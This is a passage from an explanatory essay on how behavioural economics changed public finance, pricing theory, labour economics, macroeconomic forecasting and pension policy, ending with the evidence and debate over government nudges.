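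The sizes of these categories depend heavily on how articles are sorted. Galofré-Vilà tried three ways of assigning articles from their titles and abstracts, and the share in microeconomics ranged from 14 to 25 per cent. None of the ten categories is behavioural. An article on why workers fail to join a pension plan could be classed as public finance, labour or finance, and Angrist and colleagues' list of nine fields would also split up behavioural work. Studies of this kind can therefore measure the growing use of data but not the growth of behavioural economics.

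The comparison is rough, because Geiger counted articles containing a phrase and Angrist and colleagues counted citations. Still, the rise from almost nothing to 4 per cent of articles is much smaller than the 20-point rise in citation share. Even if the keyword search missed half of all behavioural work, the shift towards data was the larger change.

Behavioural economics probably helped that shift by making experiments respectable, but it is unlikely to have caused it. Angrist and the economist Jörn-Steffen Pischke credit the shift to better research designs, such as randomised trials and comparisons between similar groups that a policy happened to treat differently. Braesemann found that behavioural articles were no more likely to use data than economics articles in general, and behavioural economics' own specialties formed around theory.

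The two changes affect the rational-actor model differently. Suppose one state raises its minimum wage, its neighbour does not, and an economist compares restaurant employment on either side of the border. Her estimate does not depend on whether the owners maximise profit, satisfice or copy each other. She needs a model of behaviour only to explain the result or to predict the effect of a much larger rise.

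Many economists now rarely use any model of choice, so those who do not cite Kahneman and Tversky are not necessarily defending the rational-actor model. The small share of behavioural articles understates how far economists have moved from the assumptions of the 1950s, though the move may not have been towards psychology.

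## Which branches of economics changed in substance, and which did not?

Some branches of economics depend on a model of choice. Public economics, the study of taxes and government spending, needs one to work out who bears a tax and how much harm it does. Its textbook model assumes that buyers respond to a dollar of tax exactly as they do to a dollar increase in price.

### A tax that shoppers overlook

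Most American shops leave sales tax out of the shelf price and add it at the till. For three weeks in 2006, Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft put extra tags on about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants in a Californian supermarket. The tags showed the price with the 7.375 per cent tax included, so a $5.00 deodorant was also marked $5.37. The tags did not change what customers paid, so anyone who already allowed for the tax had no reason to buy less. Sales fell by about 8 per cent compared with untagged products and nearby stores. In a survey, most customers knew which goods were taxed, so they had apparently not thought of the tax while choosing.

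From this and the usual response to price changes, the three economists estimated in 2009 that shoppers treated the tax as if it were about 35 per cent of its real size. Unfamiliar tags might have put people off for other reasons, but evidence on beer points the same way. In American states, the shelf price of beer includes excise duty but not sales tax. Between 1970 and 2003, increases in the duty reduced beer drinking far more than equal increases in sales tax.

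Let θ be the share of a tax that buyers take into account. Suppose shops sell an item for $10, which is what it costs them, and customers buy 200 − 10p units at a price of p. Without a tax they buy 100. A $1 tax on the shelf price cuts this to 90, and the ten lost sales would have brought buyers a total of $5 more than the goods cost. With θ at 0.35, customers behave as if the price were $10.35 and buy 96.5. The waste is then

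½ × 0.35 × 3.5 = $0.61

In general it is θ² times the textbook figure. The hidden tax also raises more money, $96.50 instead of $90. But the tax can still do harm, because people who spend more than they meant to must cut back on something else, and they may cut the wrong thing.

When customers react less to a tax added at the till than to an equal rise in the shelf price (θ below 1), it matters whether the law collects the tax from the shop or from the customer, contrary to what textbooks teach. A tax on the shop shows up in the shelf price, so customers cut back more and shops have to absorb more of it.

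Dmitry Taubinsky and Alex Rees-Jones repeated the test in 2018 with almost 3,000 online shoppers, who reacted to sales tax as if it were a quarter of its size. They also found that using an average θ can understate the waste. If half of all buyers in the example notice the whole tax and half notice none of it, the average θ is 0.5 and the formula gives a waste of $1.25. The true figure is $2.50, all of it from the attentive half. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones estimated that differences in attention between people at least tripled the waste. Tripling the tax rate also nearly doubled people's attention, so a θ measured on a small tax can't be applied to a large one.

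In 2020, Emmanuel Farhi and Xavier Gabaix reworked the general theory of optimal taxation for people who misperceive taxes. The field's working model has changed, though it still contains the old one as the case θ = 1, in which people perceive taxes correctly. Much of public economics never needed to choose between the two models, because economists can measure the effect of a tax, like that of a minimum wage, without a model of choice. They do need one to judge whether the tax leaves people worse off.

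### Gyms and hotel rooms

Firms choose how to present their own prices, though the supermarket didn't leave tax off its shelf prices to exploit anyone. Economists in industrial organisation, the study of how firms compete, had mostly asked what firms would charge customers who understood the offer.

The best-known exception is the gym members who paid $70 a month for about four visits. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members and calculated that those on monthly contracts gave up about $600 each over their membership. The people they surveyed expected to go about nine and a half times a month on average. Monthly members were also 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had signed up for a whole year, although they were paying extra for the right to leave. A wish to force themselves to exercise doesn't explain why people expected to go twice as often as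 members went.

In 2004 DellaVigna and Malmendier had worked out how a gym should price for members with present bias. Suppose a visit costs the gym c, brings the member a health benefit b later, and takes an effort now that varies evenly from day to day. The gym charges a fee to join and a price p per visit. Its most profitable price is

p = c − (1 − β)b

where β measures the members' present bias, as in Laibson's formula. With β = 1 the gym charges what a visit costs. If β is 0.7, the cost $3 and the benefit $20, the formula gives −$3. Gyms can hardly pay people to turn up, so they let members in free and earn their money from the fee. When the pleasure comes first and the bill later, as with borrowing on a credit card, the same reasoning puts the price above cost.

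Gabaix and Laibson asked in 2006 why competition doesn't drive out hidden charges. Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide, and half of the guests each pay $40 in telephone and parking charges they never considered, all of it profit. Competing hotels bid the room rate down to $80. Wary guests go to $10 worth of trouble to avoid the extras, so their stay costs them $90.

Suppose an honest rival offers a room at $100 with no traps and advertises what the other hotels are doing. Guests who see the advertisement learn to avoid the extras, which makes the trap hotel at $90 a better deal for them than the honest one, so the rival has paid for advertising that helps its competitors. This result depends on having enough unwary guests. If only one in five guests were unwary, the trap hotel's room rate would be $92, a wary guest's stay there would cost $102, and she would choose the honest hotel.

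The ticket website StubHub ran a test of this kind on its customers in 2015. It showed some users the full price from the start and showed others the fees only at checkout. Those who saw the fees late spent about 21 per cent more, and the company went back to showing them late.

Pricing theorists now routinely include naive customers in their models. Economists who estimate demand from sales data have changed less. Their usual method, which Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes published in 1995, assumes that each buyer picks the product that gives her the most utility. In such a model, a customer who overlooks a fee looks the same as one who doesn't mind paying it.

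### How long a taxi driver works

Labour economists argued for more than 20 years about whether New York taxi drivers behave as the rational-actor model predicts. Drivers in the 1980s and 1990s leased a cab for a fixed fee, kept the fares and went home when they liked. Under the model, they should work longer on busy days, when they earn more per hour, and go home early on quiet ones.

Camerer, Linda Babcock, Loewenstein and Thaler reported in 1997 that many taxi drivers worked fewer hours on days when their hourly wage was higher. Among inexperienced drivers, hours fell by about 10 per cent when the wage rose by 10 per cent, as they would if each driver stopped on reaching a fixed sum for the day. A driver who wants $240 a day and earns $20 an hour on Monday and $30 on Tuesday works 12 hours and then 8, and makes $480. Two ten-hour days would bring him $500, and working 8 hours and then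 12 would bring $520.

The hourly wage in such data is the day's takings divided by the hours worked, so an error in the recorded hours also distorts the wage. If a driver takes in $200 over ten hours but the record says eight, he appears to have worked a shorter day at a higher wage than he did. Camerer's group dealt with this by using other drivers' earnings on the same day to measure how busy the day was.

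Henry Farber, a labour economist at Princeton, made the deeper objection that earnings change so much from hour to hour that a day has no single wage. In 2005 he looked instead at whether a driver stopped after each trip, and found that this depended mainly on how long the driver had been working. In 2008 he estimated drivers' income targets directly. A driver's target varied so much from day to day that it predicted little, and most shifts ended before the driver reached it.

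Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng replied in 2011, applying Botond Kőszegi and Rabin's 2006 theory to Farber's own data. Tversky and Kahneman had offered no theory of the reference point, and this one sets it at what people expected. Crawford and Meng took a driver's usual hours and takings for that day of the week as his expectations. With targets for both hours and income in the model, loss aversion fitted the data again.

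The revised theory explained fewer early finishes, because a driver who expects a busy Friday sets a higher target for it, and only a surprise can send him home early. In 2015 Farber used the records of every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013 and found that only about an eighth of the variation in earnings was unexpected. Drivers worked longer when pay was good, whether they had expected it or not. New drivers who did not do this tended either to learn or to quit, much as card dealers lose the endowment effect with experience.

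In 2021, Neil Thakral and Linh Tô still found evidence of income targets in these records. Earnings from the past few hours made a driver more likely to stop, while earnings from early in the shift had little effect. The target seems to adjust to earnings during the day.

Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette found evidence for both sides in a randomised experiment that raised the commission of bicycle messengers in Zurich by 25 per cent for four weeks. The messengers signed up for many more shifts, as the rational-actor model predicts, but brought in about 6 per cent less on each. Only those who showed loss aversion in a separate test slowed down.

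Labour economists still start from the old model, which did better than behavioural models on the main question of whether people work more when pay is temporarily high. Behavioural models have done better on unemployment. In 2005 Hungary changed its unemployment benefits so that they fell in two steps instead of one, at about the same total cost. DellaVigna and three co-authors found that people left unemployment faster around each cut and then more slowly, as if they were getting used to the lower income. The standard model of job search does not easily fit this pattern.

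### Forecasts in macroeconomics

Macroeconomists once assumed that people make systematic mistakes. Before the 1970s, many of their models had people forecast inflation from its past values, as Cherrier (2026) recalls in *On the microeconomic foundations of macro stabilisation*. Lucas and Sargent then introduced rational expectations, which ruled out such mistakes. Most younger economists adopted their mathematics, but many rejected their conclusion that governments cannot steer the economy. Behavioural economists therefore had to reintroduce the systematic mistakes that macroeconomists had recently been proud to remove.

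If forecasters are rational, their errors should be unpredictable. Using survey data, Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko showed in 2015 that errors in the average professional forecast of American inflation were predictable. When forecasters raised their average forecast by one percentage point, inflation turned out about 1.2 points higher than the new forecast.

This alone doesn't prove that anyone is irrational, because some forecasters may not yet have heard the news. In 2020 Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Shleifer therefore examined each forecaster's errors separately and found that individuals mostly overreact. The two findings are compatible. Suppose inflation is about to rise by 2 points, and four forecasters in ten learn of it and raise their forecasts by 3. The average forecast rises by only 1.2, which is too little, although everyone who revised her forecast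 raised it too much. Slow-spreading news can explain why the average moves too little, but it can't explain the individual errors, since a rational forecaster would not keep overreacting to her own information.

Gabaix put a similar failing into the main model of monetary policy in 2020. In this model, known as New Keynesian, firms change prices only now and then, so a change in interest rates affects output. One equation describes spending and another prices:

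x = M × (expected x next quarter) − σ(r − r*)

π = δN × (expected π next quarter) + κx

Here x is how far output is above normal, r is the interest rate after inflation, r* is its normal level, and π is inflation. The parameters σ and κ measure how strongly spending and prices respond. In the standard version, M and N are 1. Gabaix set them at 0.85 and 0.80, so that people give events less weight the further in the future they are.

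The difference is greatest for promises about future interest rates. Suppose the central bank promises to cut r by one point for a single quarter, five years from now. In the standard model, spending today rises as much as it would after an immediate cut, because each quarter's output depends fully on the next. With δ at 0.99, inflation today rises about 19 times as much as it would after an immediate cut, because firms add up all the quarters of higher output in between when they set prices. With Gabaix's numbers, the promise has 4 per cent (0.85²⁰) of an immediate cut's effect on output today and about 44 per cent of its effect on inflation.

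After 2008, central banks promised to keep interest rates low, and the effects were far smaller than the standard model predicted. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York named this the forward guidance puzzle. Gabaix's model also makes tax cuts more powerful, because people do not fully foresee the taxes that will pay for them. In the standard model, if the central bank responds weakly to inflation, inflation can rise merely because people expect it to, and Gabaix's model reduces this risk.

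Economists can solve the forward guidance puzzle without any psychology. Alisdair McKay, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson showed in 2016 that promises about distant interest rates also lose much of their force if households worry about losing income when they can't borrow. Gabaix's form of discounting also implies that people always react too little to news, but George-Marios Angeletos, Zhen Huo and Karthik Sastry found in 2021 that forecasts react too little at first and then overshoot. They took this as evidence against Gabaix's mechanism and in favour of one that combines slow-spreading news with extrapolation. Macroeconomists broadly agree that forecasts are not rational in the old sense, but they have not agreed on a replacement.

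Central banks have dealt with this by keeping more than one model. The Federal Reserve's main model, FRB/US, can assume either that people have rational expectations or that they forecast from past statistical relationships. The European Central Bank has a separate model for each approach. In the statistical versions, people behave more like the econometricians Sargent described than like the people Kahneman and Tversky studied.

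### The 2026 prize

In October 2026 the Nobel prize in economics went to Robert Hall of Stanford and Michael Woodford of Columbia, who did much to build these models. Hall's best-known contribution is a test from 1978. Suppose a worker learns in March that she will get a rise in September. If she plans ahead and can borrow, she starts spending more in March. By September the rise is no longer news and her spending does not change. In general,

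spending next year = spending this year + the effect of news

so nobody should be able to predict changes in spending. Hall found that past income indeed did not help to predict them in American data, though past share prices did.

Cherrier reports that in 1982 Hall and Frederic Mishkin estimated that about 80 per cent of households behave this way. John Campbell and Gregory Mankiw later estimated from national totals that about half of all income went to people who spent what they currently earned. Such people need not be irrational, because a household that can't borrow may have no choice.

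Woodford's contribution was to combine forward-looking households with firms that keep their prices fixed for a time. Timo Boppart of the prize committee gave the example of an ice-cream van driver who sets one price for the whole summer and so has to think about the weather and the tourists first (Zherukha, *Two U.S. economists win Nobel for work incorporating consumers' views*, 2026). Woodford's 2003 book, *Interest and Prices*, built a theory of monetary policy on this idea, with rational expectations throughout.

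The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences did not present the award as a verdict on rationality. Its press release, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2026*, calls households and firms "forward looking" and mentions neither rational expectations nor any departure from them. Looking ahead is a weaker requirement than forecasting correctly, and Gabaix's households also look ahead. But the work the Academy singled out does assume rational expectations, so in practice the Academy rewarded the older model. The American Economic Association's *Congratulations to Robert E. Hall and Michael Woodford* (2026) comes closest to allowing for exceptions, by noting that the share of forward-looking consumers is now a crucial element of macroeconomic models.

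The press release does not mention two strands of Woodford's more recent work. In 2019 he published a version of the theory in which people plan only a few quarters ahead, and three Federal Reserve economists later found that it fitted American data better than versions with rational expectations. With Mel Win Khaw and Ziang Li, he also traced caution about small bets to imprecise perception, and the National Academies cite this work in their history of behavioural economics.

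In *A Nobel Prize for Being Wrong* (Jacobin, 2026), Francesco Lamperti and Andrea Roventini argue that the laureates' models encouraged an illusion of stability before the 2008 crisis. Macroeconomists have mostly responded to that crisis by adding differences between households to their models, rather than mistakes. In 2026 the American Economic Association gave its Clark Medal, for economists under 40, to Ludwig Straub, whose models show how policy works when some households spend much more of an extra dollar than others.

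### Where the old model is still the default

Behavioural economists have made progress in finance and household saving, where researchers can compare what a person did with a fairly clear standard. They have made much less progress in areas where large firms make the decisions.

Auctions of oil leases are a good example, because the winner's curse should be at its worst there. Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter studied the 1959 to 1969 American sales of offshore tracts next to known deposits. A company that had drilled next door knew far more than an outsider. An outsider that bid the average value of such tracts would win mostly the poor ones, since the neighbour would outbid it for the rest. In theory, outsiders should bid low enough to break even, while neighbours make a profit. Hendricks and Porter found roughly this in 1988. Oil companies employ specialists, bid often and eventually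 learn what each tract was worth.

Market design, in which economists write the rules for auctions and for matching pupils with schools, also began by assuming that participants were fully rational, but some of its theory has changed. In one kind of sealed auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If a painting is worth $100 to you, you should bid $100, because a higher bid changes the outcome only when it makes you overpay. Laboratory subjects often bid more. Standard theory treats this auction as equivalent to one in which the price rises until one bidder is left, but in that auction nearly all subjects drop out when the price reaches what the item is worth to them.

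Shengwu Li explained the difference in 2017. Once the price in the rising auction reaches the $100 that the painting is worth to you, staying in can't leave you better off than dropping out. In the sealed auction, an excessive bid might win the painting for $5 and an honest one might win nothing, so you have to think through the other bids to see that an honest bid is best. Li's definition of an "obviously" best strategy lets designers choose rules that people can follow without that reasoning.

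Trade economists have kept the rational-actor model almost untouched, and their reason is mainly practical. Costas Arkolakis, Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare showed in 2012 that in several leading models a country's gain from trade is

1 − s^(1/ε)

where s is the share of spending that goes on home-produced goods and ε measures how strongly trade falls when its costs rise. For the United States in 2000, with s at 0.93 and ε at 5, the gain is about 1.4 per cent of income. The formula needs only two numbers because it takes what people buy as proof of what benefits them. An economist who thought that shoppers misjudged their purchases would need some other measure of benefit, and trade economists have not settled on one.

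## What did the change do to public policy, and how well did it work?

If a government doubts that people's purchases show what is good for them, it needs another measure of benefit. In 2003 Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed using people's own standards. Under their approach, which they called libertarian paternalism, a government or employer steers people towards what would make them better off by those standards but leaves them free to choose otherwise.

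Thaler and Sunstein's main example was a cafeteria. The director has to put the food in some order, and customers take more of what they see first. She can arrange it at random, to maximise profit, or so that customers eat what they would on reflection wish they had eaten, but every arrangement influences what they choose. Their 2008 book *Nudge* defined a nudge as any change in how options are presented that neither removes options nor materially changes incentives. A nudge must also be "easy and cheap to avoid", as Sunstein put it in a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books. Putting fruit at eye level is therefore a nudge, but banning junk food is not.

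### Why economists could accept it

Economists who distrusted bans had little reason to fear a nudge, because anyone who already chooses well can ignore it. In 2003, Colin Camerer and four colleagues turned this idea into a test for policy, which they called asymmetric paternalism. A policy passes if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and does little harm to others.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers. Thirty would gain $500 each from joining the pension plan but never get round to filling in the form, and 70 have good reasons to stay out. If the firm enrols everyone and opting out takes $10 worth of trouble, the 30 gain $15,000 and the 70 lose $700. If the firm makes the plan compulsory, at a cost of $200 to each unwilling member, the 30 gain the same amount but the 70 lose $14,000. Suppose instead that only two of the 100 workers are procrastinators. Automatic enrolment still roughly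 breaks even, with a gain of $1,000 against a cost of $980, but a compulsory plan costs $19,600 for the same gain. An economist could therefore support automatic enrolment without first deciding how irrational people are.

The idea also had political appeal. The New York Times article *Want to Put a Price Tag on Nature?* attributes its rapid spread to its promise of liberal outcomes, such as safer roads, without the heavy regulation that conservatives disliked.

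Some libertarians were unconvinced. Joshua Wright and Douglas Ginsburg, a law professor and a federal judge, objected in 2012 that behavioural economists ignored the value of leaving people free to make mistakes. It is also hard for an employer to tell which choice is best for workers "by their own standards". A worker with expensive credit card debt may be right to stay out of the pension plan, but her employer can't see the debt. The freedom to opt out also protects least the people a default affects most, because they are the ones who don't get round to changing it.

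### From a finding to a law

The pension example came from real firms. A 401(k) is an American pension account to which employees, and often their employers, contribute. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large company that had stopped waiting for employees to sign up for its 401(k) and begun enrolling new ones at 3 per cent of pay unless they declined. Among employees with similar lengths of service, participation was 49 per cent under the old rule and 86 per cent under the new one. The company's contribution was the same under both rules, so a rational employee had almost no reason to behave differently.

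Most of the new members kept the 3 per cent contribution rate and the cautious fund that the company had picked for them. Few earlier employees had chosen that combination, and some of the new members would probably have saved more if they had had to decide for themselves.

Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed Save More Tomorrow to raise low pension saving rates. Employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pension. Someone earning $2,000 a month and saving 3.5 per cent keeps $1,930 before tax. If her pay rises by 3.5 per cent and her saving rate by three points, she keeps about $1,935, so her pay packet doesn't shrink. She gives up nothing when she signs up, which suits a person with present bias, and inertia then helps keep her enrolled. Thaler and Benartzi reported in 2004 that at the first company to try the plan, those who joined raised their saving from 3.5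 to 13.6 per cent of pay in 40 months. They had volunteered, though, and may differ from employees who didn't.

The Pension Protection Act of 2006 encouraged American employers to enrol employees in retirement plans automatically and raise their contributions each year. The SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 requires most new 401(k) plans to do both unless the employee opts out. Ten states also require employers without a 401(k) to enrol their workers in individual retirement accounts.

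Britain legislated for automatic enrolment in workplace pensions in 2008 and phased it in from 2012, beginning with the largest employers. Participation among eligible employees rose from 55 per cent in 2012 to 88 per cent in 2021. The minimum contribution rose from 2 per cent of qualifying earnings to 5 and then 8 per cent without a significant increase in opting out. But the employer has to pay 3 of the 8 percentage points, and a worker who leaves the scheme gives that up, so the British policy combines a nudge for workers with a mandate for firms.

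### Smaller than first thought

Early studies mostly measured what employees contributed soon after joining a firm, or what those who stayed contributed later. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), several of whom had done the early studies, asked in *Smaller than We Thought?* how much of the money remained after people changed jobs. They compared about 62,000 employees hired in the year after nine American firms introduced automatic savings policies with about 56,000 hired in the year before. For each employee, they calculated the constant share of pay that would have produced the savings that person left with, assuming a 5 per cent annual return.

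Under the optimistic assumptions suggested by early work, automatic saving policies raised saving by an average of 2.6 per cent of income. With everything counted, the average was 0.6 per cent. For someone earning $40,000, those figures equal $1,040 and $240 a year. Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6 per cent of income, automatic increases on top of existing enrolment added 0.2 per cent, and introducing both together added 0.8 per cent.

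One reason is that employees left to enrol themselves eventually do so, and they raise their contributions faster than those enrolled automatically, so much of the early gap closes. Employees also refused the automatic increases more often than expected. Benartzi and Thaler had reported that about 85 per cent accepted when increases were the default, but their data mostly showed only who had opted out before the first increase was due. In 21 plans that Choi and colleagues followed, only 43 per cent of employees had their contributions rise on the first scheduled date, and 29 per cent on the third.

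Changing jobs causes much of the remaining loss in savings. Suppose a worker starts by saving 3 per cent of her pay and her rate rises by a point a year. After six years in one job, she has saved an average of 5.5 per cent. If she changes employer every two years and starts again at 3 per cent each time, she has averaged 3.5. She may also lose the employer's contributions, because many firms let employees keep them only after some years of service. Finally, she can take the money out when she leaves, and the present bias that kept her from joining the plan makes the cash tempting. Employees in the study withdrew 42 per cent of their balances in cash when they left, though those under 59½ usually paid a 10 per cent tax penalty.

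Nine firms are a small sample. The much larger set of plans run by the investment company Vanguard had a higher acceptance rate for automatic increases, at 60 per cent or slightly more. When Choi and colleagues used the Vanguard rates, the effect of introducing both policies rose to 1.1 per cent of income, still well below the early figures. They suggest making old pension balances harder to cash in and letting workers carry a high contribution rate to the next job.

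Their results shouldn't simply be applied to Britain, where savers generally can't touch a pension before 55. But Choukhmane, an economist at MIT, found that British workers also catch up, with those not enrolled automatically saving more later. Earlier studies had concluded that people behaved as if opting out cost thousands of dollars, which was hard to believe when it took only a short form. If workers can catch up, a cost of around $250 is enough to explain why they accept the default. This brings the explanation somewhat closer to the rational-actor model, since postponing a pension is a smaller mistake than never having one. Choukhmane concludes that automatic enrolment makes society better off if policymakers are more patient than workers or care more about people on low incomes.

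### Nudge units

David Cameron's government set up the Behavioural Insights Team in the British Cabinet Office in 2010. In one of its best-known trials, tax collectors added a sentence to reminder letters telling late payers that nine in ten people paid on time and that they were in the small minority who had not. The share who paid within about three weeks rose by around five percentage points. The team became a company in 2014, with the Cabinet Office keeping a share, and the innovation charity Nesta took full ownership in 2021.

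Barack Obama's White House set up a similar team in 2014. It lapsed in 2017, after Donald Trump took office, but the Office of Evaluation Sciences, inside the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing, kept running trials. By 2018 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had counted about 200 public bodies worldwide that used behavioural findings. *Nudging and Its Discontents* (Sunstein, 2026) lists users ranging from the World Health Organization and the World Bank to practitioners in Peru, Singapore and South Africa. Much of their work is modest, such as rewriting letters, shortening forms and sending reminders, which governments can test by randomly varying what they send.

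The nudge units' trials provide an unusually good check on the academic literature. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest units in the United States. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised take-up of things such as vaccines and benefits by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The average in the units' trials was 1.4 points, which DellaVigna and Linos still call sizable. They attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to journals' preference for significant results, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudge tested.

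A hypothetical example shows how much selective publication can exaggerate the effect of nudges. Suppose every nudge raises take-up by 1.4 percentage points, from a baseline of about 50%. In a trial with 550 people in each group, chance typically moves the measured effect by about three points in either direction, so the effect must reach about 5.9 points to be statistically significant. Roughly one trial in 15 reaches that threshold, and the average effect measured in those trials is about 7.2 points. If journals publish only those trials, nudges will look about five times as effective as they are. With 55,000 people in each group, nearly every trial would be significant, and the published average would be about right.

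DellaVigna and Linos assumed that the units' results were free of selection because they had every trial, but *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* tested the same results and found signs of selective reporting. The 1.4-point figure also excludes changes to defaults, the type of nudge used in automatic enrolment.

### Does the average nudge work?

A 2022 meta-analysis by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues statistically pooled more than 440 effects from more than 200 studies of nudges, including defaults. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, enough to raise take-up of an offer from 50 to about 67 per cent. They found moderate publication bias but concluded that nudging was effective and widely applicable.

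Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data and got an effect size of 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. In the same example, 0.04 raises take-up from 50 to 51.6 per cent. That is close to the 1.4 points the government units found, though the paper's title makes the two results sound contradictory. Whether an effect this small should be dismissed as "no evidence" depends partly on what the nudge costs. Improving a sentence in a letter the tax office is already sending costs almost nothing, and a 1.4-point increase among 100,000 recipients is 1,400 more people.

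The average effect of nudges is in any case little help to a policymaker choosing between a reminder and a new default, because it pools them with measures as different as rearranged cafeterias. Maier and colleagues found that effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the typical one hardly works at all. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) took this variation as the main lesson in their reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. Defaults appear to be stronger than most nudges. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts their average effect at 0.58 standard deviations, but from only 14 estimates and with a range from 0.17 to 1.00. The pension study also shows that even a strong default can lose most of its effect over time.

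### Did nudges get in the way of reform?

Nick Chater, a psychologist who had advised the British team, and George Loewenstein were early supporters of nudging but now think it did harm. They distinguish policies that try to improve individuals' choices within the existing system from policies that change the system, and argue that the companies with most to lose from regulation promote the first kind. In an extract from their 2026 book *It's on You*, published by Science Friday as *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*, they cite the oil company BP, which marketed the idea of a personal carbon footprint while opposing measures to cut emissions. They count themselves among the behavioural scientists who looked for the causes of social problems in individual failings. In an interview for CHIBE's *Why Fixing Systems Matters More Than Fixing People*, Loewenstein called nudges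 "a bit of a distraction" from fundamental reform.

Pensions illustrate the argument that nudges can displace stronger policies. Australia requires employers to pay 12 per cent of earnings into workers' pensions, while automatic enrolment in the American study raised saving by only 0.6 per cent of income. Workers also offset some compulsory saving by saving less elsewhere or borrowing more, but Choi and colleagues cite an estimate that this cancels only about 30 per cent of the increase. It is harder to show that governments would have chosen compulsion if nudges had not been available.

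Trevor Jackson, an economic historian, made a broader criticism, which Sunstein quotes at length, in The New York Review of Books. Jackson argued that behavioural economists treated public policy as a matter of consumer choice. In his view, this strengthened the Chicago school's free-market thinking, which they could have opposed, and let Democrats treat political conflicts as technical problems. He wrote that governments lost a decade in which they could have acted on climate change and inequality, "but a lot of calorie counts got displayed".

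Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, replied in November 2026 that the administration had issued more than 2,000 regulations in those years. The vast majority were not nudges, he wrote, and they included strong rules on climate, workplace safety and health insurance. He added that nobody thinks governments should only nudge, and that a person can favour both graphic warnings on cigarettes and high cigarette taxes. He sees "no reliable evidence" that nudges crowd out stronger measures, and knows of no case in North America or Europe where they have.

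There is some evidence that nudges weaken support for stronger policies, though it concerns opinions and not laws. In six experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge that enrolled households in green energy by default. The participants in one experiment were people involved in making policy. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve and played down the cost of the tax. This fits the explanation that nudges offer false hope of a painless solution, and suggests that honest figures, such as 1.4 points or 0.6 per cent of income, would remove most of the danger.

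Sunstein's count of regulations is better evidence against the claim that nothing meaningful was done than against the charge about ideas, and as a former official he is hardly neutral on either. Jackson's account does not easily explain the free-market critics, who attacked libertarian paternalism as a threat to liberty and evidently did not regard it as help. The calorie counts are an awkward example too, because the law that required chain restaurants to display them, the Affordable Care Act of 2010, also extended health insurance to millions of Americans.
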